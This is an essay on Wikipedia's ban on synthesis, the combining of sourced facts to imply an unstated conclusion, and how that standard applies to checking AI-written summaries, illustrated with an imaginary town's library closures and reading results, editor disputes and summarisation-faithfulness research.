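# Unstated conclusions in AI summaries: Wikipedia's ban on synthesis and how well automatic measures can apply it

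## How a faithful summary differs from a new claim

An unstated conclusion is a claim that a summary states or implies by combining sourced material, but that no source states. The English-language Wikipedia bans such claims in its no original research policy, which illustrates the ban with two sentences about the United Nations. Both begin with the organisation's stated aim of maintaining international peace and security. One continues "but since its creation there have been 160 wars", and the other continues "and since its creation there have been only 160 wars".

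The version with "but" suggests that the UN has failed, while the version with "only" suggests that it has done rather well, because "only" makes 160 sound like fewer than expected. Both versions state the same two facts, and an editor could cite a reliable source for each, but neither source contains the judgment of the UN that the wording implies. *No original research/sandbox*, a page on which editors try out wording for the policy, notes that the sentence with "but" implies a conclusion without stating one.

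Wikipedia calls this synthesis. It is one kind of original research, the site's wider term for material that has no reliable published source. The problem extends well beyond encyclopedias, because language models now write many summaries, often with citations, and a model can join two well-sourced facts just as an editor can. Someone who checks such a summary citation by citation may find that each source supports the fact it is cited for.

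### Four summaries of two notes

An example helps show where restating sources becomes drawing a new conclusion. Suppose a writer has two source notes about an imaginary town, Aldmere.

> From a council report: In March 2023 the council closed Aldmere's two branch libraries, Eastgate and Mill Lane. In 2022 Eastgate lent 41,000 books and Mill Lane lent 23,000.

> From a school inspectors' report: In 2022, 68% of Aldmere's eleven-year-olds reached the expected standard in reading. In 2024, 61% did.

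The writer might write, "Aldmere's council shut the Eastgate and Mill Lane branch libraries in March 2023." This is a restatement, because the council report contains the same statement in nearly the same words. Wikipedia allows rewording that keeps the substance.

The writer might also condense the inspectors' report to "Reading results among Aldmere's eleven-year-olds fell between 2022 and 2024." This sentence leaves out the percentages and uses a word, "fell", that isn't in the report, but it adds no information. A reader can find the lines in the report that support it and needs nothing else to confirm it.

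A writer might add up figures and state, "The branches that closed had lent 64,000 books in 2022." The reader won't find 64,000 in either report, but will find 41,000 and 23,000, and anyone who adds them gets the same total. Wikipedia exempts routine calculations like this one. So does *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a standard for judging whether a source supports machine-written text. The paper also points out that a sum can depend on more than its figures. Its example adds running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes to get 558 minutes for the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. To accept the total, a reader has to know that the trilogy consists of those three films and assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions. The library total also assumes that both branches counted loans in the same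 way.

The final example, "The library closures set back children's reading in Aldmere," states a conclusion that appears in neither source. The council report doesn't mention children's reading, the inspectors' report doesn't mention libraries, and a cause can't be calculated from the dates and percentages. The cause may instead be that the schools lost teachers or that the 2024 test was harder. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same fault in language models' summaries, where a plausible cause added to a reported event can be an unsupported claim even when every name in the sentence is right.

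A softer version can still suggest a cause: "Aldmere closed its branch libraries in 2023, and by 2024 fewer of its eleven-year-olds read at the expected standard." A reader can trace each half to a source, and the word "because" is absent. But the writer has put the two facts in one sentence, so many readers will suppose that the closures caused the decline. This is the same problem as in the United Nations example, here with a plain "and" joining the facts.

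### Why truth is not the test

The closures may well have set back children's reading, and a researcher might later show this by comparing Aldmere with neighbouring towns that kept their libraries. The sentence would then have been true all along, but it would still have been the writer's own claim when it was written. Wikipedia's policy similarly requires editors to have a source before they add a fact, even if they are certain of it.

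Research on summarisation separates truth from support in much the same way. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked trained annotators to mark unsupported passages in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. One article in the BBC collection was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, but did not give the year of the election. A model's summary and the journalist's own summary both gave the year as 2016, which is accurate but unsupported by the researchers' definitions.

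In that study, more than 90% of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong. But those were 2020 models, and even then the ones with the most prior training had the highest share of their additions turn out to be true. As models learn more, checking for errors should catch fewer of their unsupported claims.

Maynez and colleagues would let a summariser draw on background knowledge as long as the result is correct, though they note that researchers have not agreed on this. Their position is easier to accept when the summary adds the year of an election, which a reader can quickly look up, than when it adds a verdict on the United Nations.

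Fabricated facts and wrong citations are easy to mistake for unstated conclusions. A fabricated fact has no basis in the sources. For example, a summary might say that a third library closed in Aldmere. In a real output reproduced by Maynez and colleagues, Zac Goldsmith becomes "Nigel Goldsmith", leader of the party UKIP. A wrong citation attaches a sound statement to a source that does not contain it, as when the writer credits the reading results to the council. *sui-1* (2026), which presents a model for summarising long documents with citations, lists these two faults separately among the things that make summaries hard to trust.

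A summary can also mislead without adding a claim, by omitting a qualification. Suppose the inspectors had warned that they changed the reading test in 2023. A summary that gave the two percentages without that warning would mislead, even though every word came from the report. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists omitted qualifications among the ways a system can find the right paper but still report it badly. It also says that a trustworthy literature review should keep the reviewing system's own conclusions separate from the observations reported in the papers.

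It is useful to distinguish these faults because they need different fixes. An editor deletes the fabricated library, moves the misplaced citation and restores the missing warning. For the claim that closures set back reading, the editor has to find a source that makes that argument about Aldmere or delete the claim. One fault can also make another worse, as when a summary leaves out the warning about the new test and the closures look like a better explanation than they are.

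### Attribution, faithfulness and entailment

When people measure summaries, attribution means that a source supports a statement. Rashkin and colleagues test for it by putting "According to" and the source before the statement, then asking whether an ordinary hearer would affirm the result with a chosen level of confidence. They don't test whether the source is right.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a summary says only what its sources support. It applies to a whole summary, while attribution applies to a single statement. Maynez and colleagues count paraphrases as faithful, along with any information a reader can infer from the document.

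In language processing, one text entails another if a reader of the first would infer that the second is true. Linguists use the word more strictly, requiring the second text to be true in every possible situation where the first is. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes the looser rule from the guidelines for an early test set, which accept an inference if it is very probable, even if it is not certain.

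Poliak's examples illustrate the looser notion. In one, a sentence about 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries entails that a team interviewed more than 60,000 adults. In another, the source sentence describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany. The claim that he is a Wimbledon champion is labeled "not entailed", even though he did win Wimbledon, because it does not follow from that sentence.

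For most of the Aldmere summaries, these definitions lead to the same judgment as Wikipedia's ban on synthesis. "According to the council, the closed branches had lent 64,000 books" sounds right, but "According to the council and the school inspectors, the closures set back children's reading" sounds wrong, and both bodies could fairly object to it.

Entailment and Wikipedia's rule do not fully agree, because entailment depends on what a reader would infer, while Wikipedia's rule depends on what a source has stated. Suppose the inspectors had added that results fell only among pupils who lived near the closed branches. Many readers would then think that the closures very probably caused the fall, and someone judging entailment might accept a sentence saying so. A Wikipedia editor would still ask which source had drawn that conclusion.

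Implied conclusions raise a further difficulty because nobody has written them down to be placed after "According to". Linguists call the contrast implied by a word like "but" a conventional implicature, a suggestion that comes with the word but doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. Rashkin and colleagues include a step for making a sentence's meaning explicit before anyone judges it. Their example turns "he was 25 years old" into a full sentence about George Harrison's age when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Filling in who "he" was, however, is a much smaller task than spelling out what a "but" implies.

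### Reasons for forbidding unstated conclusions

One reason for the ban is that readers cannot check such a conclusion just by opening its sources. *sui-1* describes the purpose of a citation as letting people trace a claim to its origin and judge how reliable it is. For an ordinary claim, the reader opens the cited page and sees whether it makes the statement. A reader who checks the claim about Aldmere's libraries finds all the facts on two pages, but still has to assess the argument without help. That takes knowledge of the subject, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

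Judging whether a synthesis is faithful can take extensive knowledge of its sources. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI tools on research about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. To count omissions, the researchers needed a closed set of 102 articles whose contents they knew in full. They also needed two experts who could spot plausible-sounding errors, one of whom had led the published human review of the same articles. According to the paper, recent studies rarely have both. The experts found the syntheses largely accurate, but the researchers still advise treating an AI-written synthesis as a list of claims to verify. Most readers of a summary don't have a closed set of sources or the expertise to check it this way.

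A reader who doubts a claim cannot easily prove that no reliable source for it exists. In *Wikipedia Teaching Materials*, a handout on editing the site, DiCaglio and Mailhos ask how anyone can know this. The search has no natural end, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the writer, who at least knows where the idea came from. Wikipedia's policy does this by requiring editors to cite sources that directly support the material.

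The other reason is that the conclusion borrows authority from the references around it. Each half of the sentence has a footnote, so the whole looks sourced, but neither the council nor the inspectors endorsed the conclusion. Wikipedia's Manual of Style describes something similar in phrases such as "research has shown" and "experts declare", which leave a statement "dressed with authority" while giving the reader no way to assess where the view comes from. A wary reader may notice that such a phrase has no reference beside it, but an unstated conclusion is harder to catch because the references beside it are real. The same references can also be cited for the opposite conclusion, as the United Nations pair shows, so their presence is not evidence for either.

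Neither reason is a strong objection to the total of 64,000 books. The reader can check the sum in seconds, and the total deserves the same trust as the council's figures, provided that the two branches counted books the same way.

### The objection that every summary implies something

Every summary leaves things out and puts what remains in some order, and readers draw conclusions from both. A critic can therefore argue that Wikipedia's ban on synthesis forbids summarising itself. The Manual of Style gives this argument some support. It lists "but", "despite", "however" and "although" among words that may imply a relationship where none exists, and it cautions that "only" and "just" imply something contrary to expectation. Even if a writer avoided all of these words, readers could still draw conclusions from the order of the sentences.

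DiCaglio and Mailhos recount a dispute over the order of two sentences in Wikipedia's article on fruitarianism, a diet of mostly fruit. The article reported that the actor Ashton Kutcher had gone to hospital with pancreas trouble after following the diet to prepare for playing Steve Jobs, the head of Apple and a onetime fruitarian. The next sentence read, "Jobs died of pancreatic cancer." A student thought this placement led readers to blame the diet for Jobs's death, and raised the matter on the article's discussion page. Other editors replied that this was not original research. DiCaglio and Mailhos still side with the student, partly because the implied claim is medical, but they judged that the article was too minor to merit a longer fight.

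The reply to the critic is that a workable rule can require whoever objects to a passage to write out the conclusion it supposedly implies, rather than forbid implication in general. For the United Nations sentence with "but", the policy itself writes out the conclusion that the UN has failed to maintain world peace. For the fruitarianism article, the conclusion would be something like "Jobs's fruitarian diet caused the cancer that killed him". People can then look for a source that states it. An objector who cannot write out a conclusion may have a fair complaint about emphasis, but has not shown that the text makes a new claim. If a summary of Aldmere's year listed the library closures between a road repair and a by-election, it would be hard to state any conclusion that the order implied.

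This reply does not settle every dispute. The student could easily name the conclusion, and the other editors still rejected the complaint. In such a case, the two sides disagree about whether ordinary readers would draw the conclusion from the passage. One way to find out is to show the passage to some readers and ask.

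## What Wikipedia's ban says and what it exempts

In April 2024, Wikipedia's no original research policy told editors not to combine material from several sources "to reach or imply a conclusion not explicitly stated by any source". Editors can reword the policy, so quotations from it need a date. The rule is a few sentences long and comes with some worked examples, footnotes and a list of exemptions. Editors base their arguments on these, and the policy has no procedure for asking readers what a passage implies.

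The ban on synthesis is still in force. *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*, a 2026 news report by ACS (the Australian Computer Society), lists the exclusion of original research among the site's content policies. It also reports that editors voted 40 to 2 for a guideline against using AI tools to generate or rewrite articles. According to the guideline, such text often violates several of those policies. Anyone relying on the exact wording of the 2024 text should still compare it with the current page.

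### The clauses of the rule

The policy uses letters to explain "multiple sources". One source states A, another states B, and an editor joins them to imply a conclusion C that neither mentions. Editors build most articles by joining sources, and this breaches the policy only when the wording adds C. An article on Aldmere, the imaginary town with two closed libraries and falling reading results, could therefore take the closures from the council report and the results from the school inspectors, provided it didn't imply a conclusion missing from both.

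A second sentence extends the ban to different parts of one source. Suppose the council had published a yearbook with a chapter on libraries and another on schools. An editor who combined the two chapters to blame the closures for the reading results would break the rule, even though one citation would support both facts. A few lines later, the policy repeats that if a source has A in one context and B in another and never connects them, editors may not write "therefore C" in any article. Wikipedia's no original research sandbox includes the one-source case in brackets in its opening sentence, which makes it clearer that both cases break the same rule. The clause matters for summaries of one long document, which can also contain a conclusion that the document never states.

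An editor can "reach" a conclusion by writing it out, as in "the library closures set back children's reading", or "imply" it by leaving the reader to draw it, as in the two sentences about the United Nations. If the policy didn't include "imply", an editor could comply by deleting the stated conclusion and keeping the sentences that lead to it.

"Explicitly" is harder to define, because the policy uses several standards. Its opening summary refers to conclusions "not clearly stated by the sources themselves", its definition of original research uses only "not stated", and a passage on reliable sources forbids conclusions "not evident in the reference". A conclusion could meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose every chapter of a long inquiry into Aldmere's schools blames the library closures for some difficulty with reading, but no sentence blames them for the fall in results.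 The conclusion that the closures caused the fall might well be evident in the inquiry, but it isn't explicitly stated there.

The most sensible interpretation of the strict word is that the source must make the claim itself, so that the reader doesn't have to infer it. The editor's wording can differ from the source's, since the policy allows rewording. An editor using the inquiry would then report only what the chapters found. Under the policy, a summary of a long discussion should reflect the source's conclusions, but those are the conclusions the source itself draws.

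The last clause lets an editor argue from A and B to C only when a reliable source has already made "the same argument concerning the topic of the article". A source isn't enough if it reaches the same conclusion by different reasoning or makes the argument about another topic. If a national study had found that library closures lower reading scores, an editor could cite it in an article on library closures. Citing it in the article on Aldmere, next to the town's own results, would suggest a finding about Aldmere that the study doesn't contain.

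### Smith, Jones and the Harvard manual

The policy's longer example comes from a real article about a dispute between two authors, here called Smith and Jones. The acceptable version reports that Smith accused Jones of plagiarism for copying references from another author's book, and that Jones replied that scholars may properly use other people's books to find new references. Each statement has a source about the dispute, and the editor draws no conclusion from them.

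The unacceptable version continues with a paragraph about a Harvard manual called *Writing with Sources*. It says that if Jones never consulted the original works, this went against the manual's advice to cite the source actually used. It then says that the manual doesn't call this plagiarism, and that it defines plagiarism as taking information, ideas, words or structure from a source without citing it. The policy treats the paragraph as an editor's opinion that Jones did not commit plagiarism, even though no sentence states that opinion.

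The policy prohibits the paragraph as a whole, but only the first sentence violates the policy on its own. It is the only sentence that names Jones, and it applies the manual to a dispute that the manual doesn't discuss. The definition reports what a published book contains and could appear in an article about the manual, as could the sentence before it.

Read alone, the first sentence is also unfavourable to Jones, because it raises the possibility of a broken rule. Only the next two sentences clear Jones, so an editor who deleted them would leave readers suspicious. If the editor deleted just the first sentence, the definition of plagiarism would directly follow Smith's accusation and Jones's reply, and it would still defend Jones. The safe fix is to remove the manual from the article, unless someone can find a source for the argument.

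That source has to discuss Smith and Jones and make the same point about the manual and plagiarism. The manual doesn't qualify because it doesn't mention them. A journal article arguing that copied references are never plagiarism wouldn't qualify either, because it is about plagiarism in general. A book review that cleared Jones on other grounds, for example because Jones had read the original works, would support a different sentence.

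If a reviewer did argue that Jones was innocent under Harvard's definition, an editor could report the argument, within limits. The policy warns against relying on passing comments, so an aside in a review of another book would be weak support. It also requires editors to indicate how prevalent a view is. The policy quotes Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, who goes further and says that a view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in Wikipedia, true or not, "except perhaps in some ancillary article".

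### Where the supporting source has to be

Two footnotes clarify much of how the rule applies. One says that a source "exists" if it has been published and survives somewhere in the world, in any language, online or off, even if the article doesn't name it. An article with no references may therefore comply, as long as readers can reasonably expect that published sources support everything in it. The policy gives the example "the capital of France is Paris", which needs no reference because nobody is likely to object and everyone knows that sources for it exist.

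The other footnote defines a source as "directly supporting" material if the information "is present explicitly in the source", so that using it doesn't violate the policy. The second half of this definition is circular, because it explains compliance with the policy in terms of compliance. Whether a source directly supports a claim therefore depends on what "explicitly" means.

Together, the footnotes separate two easily confused questions: whether any reliable source states a claim, and whether the cited source does. A sentence with a reference therefore falls into one of three cases.

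- **Its cited source states it.** "Aldmere's council closed two branch libraries in March 2023", with a reference to the council report, needs no repair.
- **Another reliable source states it, but the cited one doesn't.** The same sentence with a reference to the school inspectors' report is an example. Wikipedia's term for this is failed verification, and changing the reference repairs it.
- **No reliable source states it.** "The library closures set back children's reading in Aldmere" is in this position, however many references follow it. Unless an exemption applies, it is original research.

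A claim can move from the last group to the middle one even if the article stays the same. Suppose a regional newspaper published an education researcher's argument that the closures had set back reading in Aldmere. The sentence in the article, with the same two references, would now be a badly referenced claim instead of original research. A resident's blog post making the same argument would probably not change the claim's status, because self-published material is generally considered unreliable under the policy.

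One passage of the policy fits this scheme poorly. It classes as original research any conclusion "not directly and explicitly supported by the source", and "the source" most naturally means the one the editor cited. On that reading, a wrong reference could turn a well-documented fact into original research. But the policy defines original research as material for which no reliable published source exists, and attaches the footnote about existence to that definition, which should outweigh a loose phrase further down. The wording of the synthesis rule also supports the definition, since "any source" is broader than the sandbox's "any of the sources", which could mean only those the editor had used.

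Someone who opens only the cited page can't tell a claim with the wrong reference from a claim with no source, because in both cases the claim isn't on the page. Telling them apart takes a search. Under the policy, an editor can prove that a claim isn't original research only by citing a reliable published source "that contains the same material". An editor who can't find such a source can't show that the claim isn't original research, even if it isn't.

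"Stated nowhere" also covers more than synthesis. A fabricated fact, such as a third closed library in Aldmere, would be original research too, but not synthesis, because nobody combined material to produce it. To call a sentence a synthesis, an objector needs to identify both the sourced material it builds on and the conclusion it adds.

### Conclusions that editors may draw

The policy exempts certain operations on source material. Without these exemptions, a ban on everything that no source states would forbid some ordinary sentences, such as one giving the total of 64,000 loans from Aldmere's two closed branches, a figure that appears in neither report.

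The most basic exemption is for rewording, provided editors don't change the "meaning or implication" of the source. For example, changing "closed the branches" to "gutted the library service" would keep the event but add a judgment. Faithful translation into English and transcription of recorded speech are also exempt. The policy could hardly work without the translation exemption, since supporting sources may be in any language.

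Routine calculations are allowed if editors agree that the result is correct and is "a meaningful reflection of the sources". Adding numbers, converting units and working out someone's age almost always qualify. Harder calculations may take some mathematical knowledge to follow, and editors sometimes show the working in a footnote.

A calculation can pass one test and fail the other. The inspectors' reading figures were 68% for 2022 and 61% for 2024, and 64.5% is the correct average of the two. But the two year groups may have differed in size, and there is no figure for 2023, so presenting 64.5% as the town's average over the period would fail the second test.

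Much the same conditions apply to maps, charts, graphs and tables. An editor may state a straightforward reading of one if other editors agree that the technique is sound and the result reflects the source. For example, an editor could report the height of a bar by reading it against the axis, but couldn't explain why one bar is shorter than the next, because the chart doesn't contain the explanation.

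Editors may also make their own pictures, as long as these don't "illustrate or introduce unpublished ideas or arguments". Captions have to meet the same standard as the article's text. A photograph of the empty Eastgate library would be fine, but an editor's own graph of reading results with a vertical line at March 2023, labelled "libraries close", would imply the forbidden conclusion even if the article's text never stated it.

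The policy doesn't give one reason for all these exemptions, but most of them cover steps that different people should take in the same way. Two competent readers who add up the library loans will agree, and two translators should produce sentences with the same meaning, but the same people might well disagree about why reading results fell. This would also explain why the policy allows calculations and chart readings only when editors agree on them. Editors must normally find a published statement, but these exemptions let them rely on each other where any of them could redo the work.

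This reasoning most easily goes wrong when editors compare statistics. Under the policy, editors should not compare figures from sources that use different methodologies. Suppose a neighbouring town reported that 75% of its eleven-year-olds read well, based on their teachers' opinions, while Aldmere's 61% came from a test. The gap of 14 percentage points might come entirely from the different ways of measuring. An editor who wrote that Aldmere was "fourteen points behind its neighbour" would be claiming that the two figures measure the same thing.

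The warning refers to different sources, but the danger also arises within a single source. If the inspectors had changed their reading test between 2022 and 2024, even "results fell" would depend on the assumption that the two tests were equally hard.

### Interpreting primary sources

An editor can also draw a new conclusion from a single passage. The policy addresses this mainly by limiting the use of primary sources, which are original materials close to an event, often produced by people directly involved. Its examples include diaries, census results, trial records, and scientific papers in which researchers report their own experiments. A secondary source is at least one step removed from the event and analyses such material, as a review article does with a field's research papers.

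Whether a source is primary or secondary depends on what the editor uses it for. A military historian's book might be a secondary source on the Second World War and a primary source on the historian's own service in it. The policy also counts breaking news stories as primary sources.

Editors may use a primary source only for straightforward descriptive statements that any educated person with access to the source could verify without specialised knowledge. They can cite a novel to describe its plot, or a record label's catalogue to list a musician's recordings. Any interpretation needs a secondary source. An editor who wrote that a novel's narrator is lying would have to cite a critic who had argued this, however strongly the text suggested it.

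The synthesis rule requires a source to have stated the conclusion, and this restriction also limits which sources count. The policy accepts analytic, evaluative, interpretive or synthetic claims only if a reliable secondary source has published them. Suppose Aldmere's council had written in its own report that the closures did no harm to reading. The conclusion would be explicit, but it would come from the body that made the decision. An editor could write that the council denied any harm, since anyone can check that it did. To state as fact that the closures did no harm, the editor would need an independent analysis, or at least one further removed from the events.

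A summary that leaves out "according to the council" turns an accurate report of a primary source into a claim that the policy doesn't allow that source to support on its own.

### From physics theories to "reach or imply"

The ban began with a narrower purpose. *No original research (draft rewrite 5th December 2004 to 5th February 2005)* quotes a message that Wales sent to a Wikipedia mailing list on 3 December 2004. According to Wales, the phrase "original research" arose mainly as a practical way to deal with "physics cranks". Wikipedia's editors were not equipped to decide whether someone's new theory of physics was valid, but they could check whether reputable journals or publishers had published it.

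The draft illustrates the point with an editor writing about one of Stephen Hawking's theories. Over a beer, Hawking tells the editor that he now thinks the theory is "a load of rubbish". The editor can't put this in the article because readers have no way to confirm it. A newspaper would first have to check the story and publish it. The draft also explains that this rule applies regardless of quality, so Wikipedia would have to turn away even journalism worthy of a Pulitzer Prize if its authors tried to publish it there first.

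Wales's first message covered new material, such as a homemade theory or a private remark from Hawking. Three days later, he extended the principle to articles that contain "no new low-level claims" but combine existing work in a non-standard way. He was thinking of history, where some editors were building new narratives and citing primary sources to support them. The principle applied to such articles even if their citations were accurate, because Wikipedia was no better able to judge a new interpretation of history than a new theory of physics.

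This was a large extension, and Wales wrote that some people who fully understood why Wikipedia shouldn't derive new physics from published experiments "may fail to see how the same thing applies to history". He attributed this partly to a lack of respect for history as a profession. The editors he criticised had a reasonable case, since anyone could check their facts against the sources. Wales answered that this wouldn't check their interpretation of those facts. The current policy still quotes part of his message in a footnote to its synthesis section.

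Wikipedia's draft no original research policy included new syntheses in its definition, but only if they would amount to a "novel narrative or historical interpretation". That phrase describes an essay with a thesis better than it describes a single sentence that uses "but" to push a view. The draft also allowed whole articles to rest on primary sources if the articles made no interpretive claims, and gave apple pie and current events as examples. Under the 2024 policy, editors should not base an entire article on primary sources.

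Later versions of the policy forbade editors from joining A and B to "advance a position" that the sources did not advance. This lowered the threshold, because a single sentence can advance a position. But the phrase also suggested that the editor had to be taking a side, so an editor accused of synthesis could answer that the subject was uncontroversial and the passage favoured nobody.

"Reach or imply a conclusion" removes that defence. For a time, the section's heading used "advances a position" while the text beneath it used the newer wording. By April 2024 the heading was "Synthesis of published material". Suppose an editor noticed that Mill Lane had lent fewer books than Eastgate and had also opened for fewer hours, and wrote that the shorter hours explained the difference. It would be odd to call this a position, since nobody in Aldmere need care either way, but it is a conclusion,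 and the current wording forbids it unless a source has drawn it.

The wider wording also covers inferences that hardly anyone would dispute. The exemption for routine calculations protects some of these, but the policy has no matching exemption for routine logic. The change also narrowed the rule in one respect. An editor can advance a position just by choosing which facts to include, without implying any conclusion that an objector could write out. The earlier wording, "advance a position", arguably covered such a passage. Under the current wording, a complaint about it fits better under Wikipedia's separate policy on neutral point of view.

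## Borderline cases on which editors disagree

Wikipedia's policy doesn't settle whether editors may draw simple logical conclusions or how they should decide what a passage implies. Editors have tried to settle such points in discussion threads and essays, neither of which is policy. According to Wikipedia's explanatory essay on essays, they contain advice or opinions from one or more editors, don't represent the Wikipedia community, and are optional to follow. The threads have even less standing because few editors took part in them, but their arguments are still useful and often apply to any summary.

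*What SYNTH is not* is the essay that deals most directly with the rule ("SYNTH" is editors' shorthand for synthesis). It says that mere juxtaposition, summary and explanation are not synthesis, and that combining sources is a fault only when the result is original research. It also says that an editor who removes a passage as synthesis should first be able to say what new claim the passage makes and why the sources don't support it. The editor who wants to keep the passage then has to show that this reading is unreasonable.

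### Simple deductions

Suppose one source says that Ann is taller than Ben and another says that Ben is taller than Cal, but neither compares Ann with Cal. May an article say that Ann is taller than Cal?

The case for allowing the conclusion is that it adds nothing to the two facts. No one could deny that Ann is taller than Cal without disputing one of the sources. Wikipedia also exempts calculations from the ban. If the sources had given heights of 180 and 175 centimetres, an editor could write that Ann was five centimetres taller than Cal, so it seems strange to forbid the vaguer statement that she is taller.

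The reply is that the two sources may give heights from different times. The first might be a school record from 2010, when Ann was 150 centimetres tall and Ben was 148, and the second a team sheet from 2020, when Ben was 185 and Cal was 180. If Ann stopped growing at 165, both sources are right, but Ann is shorter than Cal. The deduction works only if both sources refer to Ben at the same age.

A strict reading of the policy favours the opponents, because neither source explicitly states the conclusion. Defenders have to argue that drawing the conclusion is like doing arithmetic. The analogy seems fair up to a point, but it means that the policy's conditions for calculations also apply, and the school record and team sheet would not meet them.

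In 2024, editors on Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard disputed a step nearly this short (*No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 51*). One editor asked whether an article could cite the philosopher Seneca for the claim that the association between mice and eating cheese goes back at least to the Roman period. The editor thought it could, because the association appears in Seneca's text and the sentence only describes that text. As a precedent, the editor pointed to the article *Pigs in culture*, which cites Heraclitus in the same way on pigs' preference for mud over clean water. The deduction is also defended in the thread as "akin to 1+1=2".

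The passage is presumably the one about a mouse eating cheese in Seneca's 48th letter to Lucilius. An editor could safely write that Seneca, a Roman, mentioned this in a letter. But the word "association" suggests that Romans in general linked mice with cheese, when Seneca may just have needed an animal and a food. Treating the line as an early case of a cultural tradition is a historian's judgment.

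Seneca quotes and mocks the deduction that because "mouse" is a syllable and a mouse eats cheese, a syllable eats cheese. Each premise is acceptable, but "mouse" refers to a word in the first and an animal in the second. The example of Ben at two ages has the same problem, though it is much harder to spot.

Sometimes an editor has to decide that two sources mean the same thing by different words. Another essay, *These are not original research*, allows this without a third source if the match is obvious from the context. If the council called a library "Eastgate" and a newspaper called it "the branch on East Gate Street", an editor could treat them as one building. The question for a checker is therefore: *do the sources mean the same thing by every term that the deduction depends on, at the same date and by the same measure?*

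### Applying a rule to figures

Suppose a regimental history reports 40 soldiers missing after a retreat, and a handbook of military law says the army treated any soldier missing for more than 30 days as a deserter. An editor combines the two sources and writes that 40 soldiers deserted.

The editor could compare this to converting miles into kilometres. One source supplies the number, the other supplies the conversion rule, and no opinion is involved. Editors routinely apply such rules without complaint, for example when they state without a source that a battle in February 1944 took place in a leap year.

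But the calendar rule requires only the year, which the source gives, while the desertion rule depends on how long each soldier was missing, which the regimental history doesn't include. Some of the 40 may have returned within a week. The handbook may have made an exception for prisoners, or the army may have suspended the rule during the retreat. Even if all 40 met the legal definition, most readers would take "deserted" to mean that the soldiers ran away, and some of them may have died during the retreat.

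The policy's Harvard manual example supports the objectors, because there too an editor applied a published definition to a case that the definition's source didn't discuss. The editor should report that 40 soldiers were missing. If the army's records listed them as deserters, the article could attribute that label to the records.

Editors had a milder version of this argument in 2021 over an article on historians' rankings of American presidents. In *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 46*, an editor questioned the last column of a table of polls, which gave each president's "most-frequent quartile". To fill it in, editors had to place each ranking in a quarter of the field and find the quarter that came up most often. The editor noted that this quartile was the most frequent only among the polls that editors had chosen for the table.

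There is a good case for the column, because the table is long, few readers want to compare every ranking themselves, and anyone who doubts an entry can recount it. But the result can depend on which polls are listed. If a president is in the top quarter in three listed polls and the second quarter in two, adding two omitted polls could reverse the result. One participant would have allowed statistics only where the sources shared a methodology. This matches the policy's warning about comparing figures, but it would rule out most summaries of polls by different organisations.

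A more exact heading, such as "most common quarter in the polls listed here", would deal with the problem of selection, because the column would then describe only the table. It wouldn't help if the polls had asked historians to judge different things. For any case of this kind, a checker can ask: *has a source applied this rule to this case, and if not, do the sources supply every fact that the rule needs?*

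### Facts placed side by side

Applying a rule at least produces a sentence that someone can challenge. Consider instead a paragraph in an article on an invented place, Metro City, with three facts from the census:

> Metro City had 476,000 residents in 2020, down from 512,000 in 2010. The share born abroad rose from 9% to 21%. Unemployment rose from 5% to 8%.

The paragraph contains no "because" or "but", and each sentence has a source. Some readers will still conclude that immigration caused older residents to leave or lose their jobs.

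Defenders of the paragraph can say that articles on cities normally contain these facts and that they have to appear somewhere. Some implied synthesis can't be avoided, because any two facts on a page may suggest a connection to somebody. If that were enough reason to remove facts, an editor could remove any unwelcome statistic by imagining what a prejudiced reader might infer from it.

*What SYNTH is not* takes this side, saying that when a juxtaposition really is synthesis, the insinuation will be obvious to everyone. It treats doubtful cases as unclear writing. This limits objections, but the policy sets no such threshold. It forbids editors to "imply" a conclusion, and people who follow an issue can see an insinuation that others miss. For example, residents of Metro City who have just had an election about immigration may read the paragraph differently from a visitor.

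In a 2012 thread in *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 23*, an editor defended lists on similar grounds, saying that the rule concerns arguments of the form "A and B, therefore C", whereas "Examples include A, B and C" draws no inference. Each item stands on its own, so an editor could reverse the order or keep only one.

This is a good defence of the list, but it doesn't cover the heading. Listing Aldmere under "Towns that closed libraries in 2023" requires a source for the closure, while listing it under "Towns where library closures harmed reading" requires a source for the harm, wherever it appears in the list. Changing the order isn't a reliable test for paragraphs either, because the three Metro City sentences could lead some readers to blame immigrants in any order.

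The editor's choice of facts is more revealing. If the site's articles on neighbouring cities give population, birthplace and employment in the same way, the editor has followed a pattern that predates the Metro City article. But if they usually give ages, housing and incomes as well, and the Metro City article omits all of these, the selection starts to look like an argument. Adding the missing facts may then work better than deleting the existing ones.

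So the question has two parts: *what conclusion would most readers draw from these facts together, and would an ordinary account of the subject have put them together anyway?*

### Background from older sources

Choosing facts is harder to defend when some of them come from sources that don't discuss the subject. For example, no source published before 13 January 2018 could have discussed the ballistic missile alert that Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly sent to residents that morning. When editors debated using such sources, one wanted to prohibit them entirely, and another wanted to judge each case separately.

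The blanket rule has support in Wikipedia's no original research policy, which requires sources that are "directly related to the topic of the article", and it is easy to apply because an editor can check a publication date in seconds. It may also keep little useful information out of the article. Reporters covered the alert at length, so if an earlier event helps to explain it, one of them has probably said so, and the editor can cite that report.

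On the other side, much useful background doesn't depend on the event at all. A 2005 textbook can explain what a ballistic missile is, perhaps better than a reporter writing in a hurry. Checking publication dates also doesn't reliably prevent synthesis, because a study of warning systems from 2019 could be just as unrelated to the Hawaii alert as one from 2009, and an editor could misuse either.

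In December 2017, Hawaii resumed monthly tests of its attack-warning sirens for the first time since the Cold War. An article on the alert could cite a report from that month for this fact, but the report couldn't support a claim that the tests were why so many people believed the alert. The case is harder if the editor makes no such claim but mentions the tests immediately before describing people hiding in bathtubs and storm drains. That order implies an explanation, so the editor should look for a later source that connects the two.

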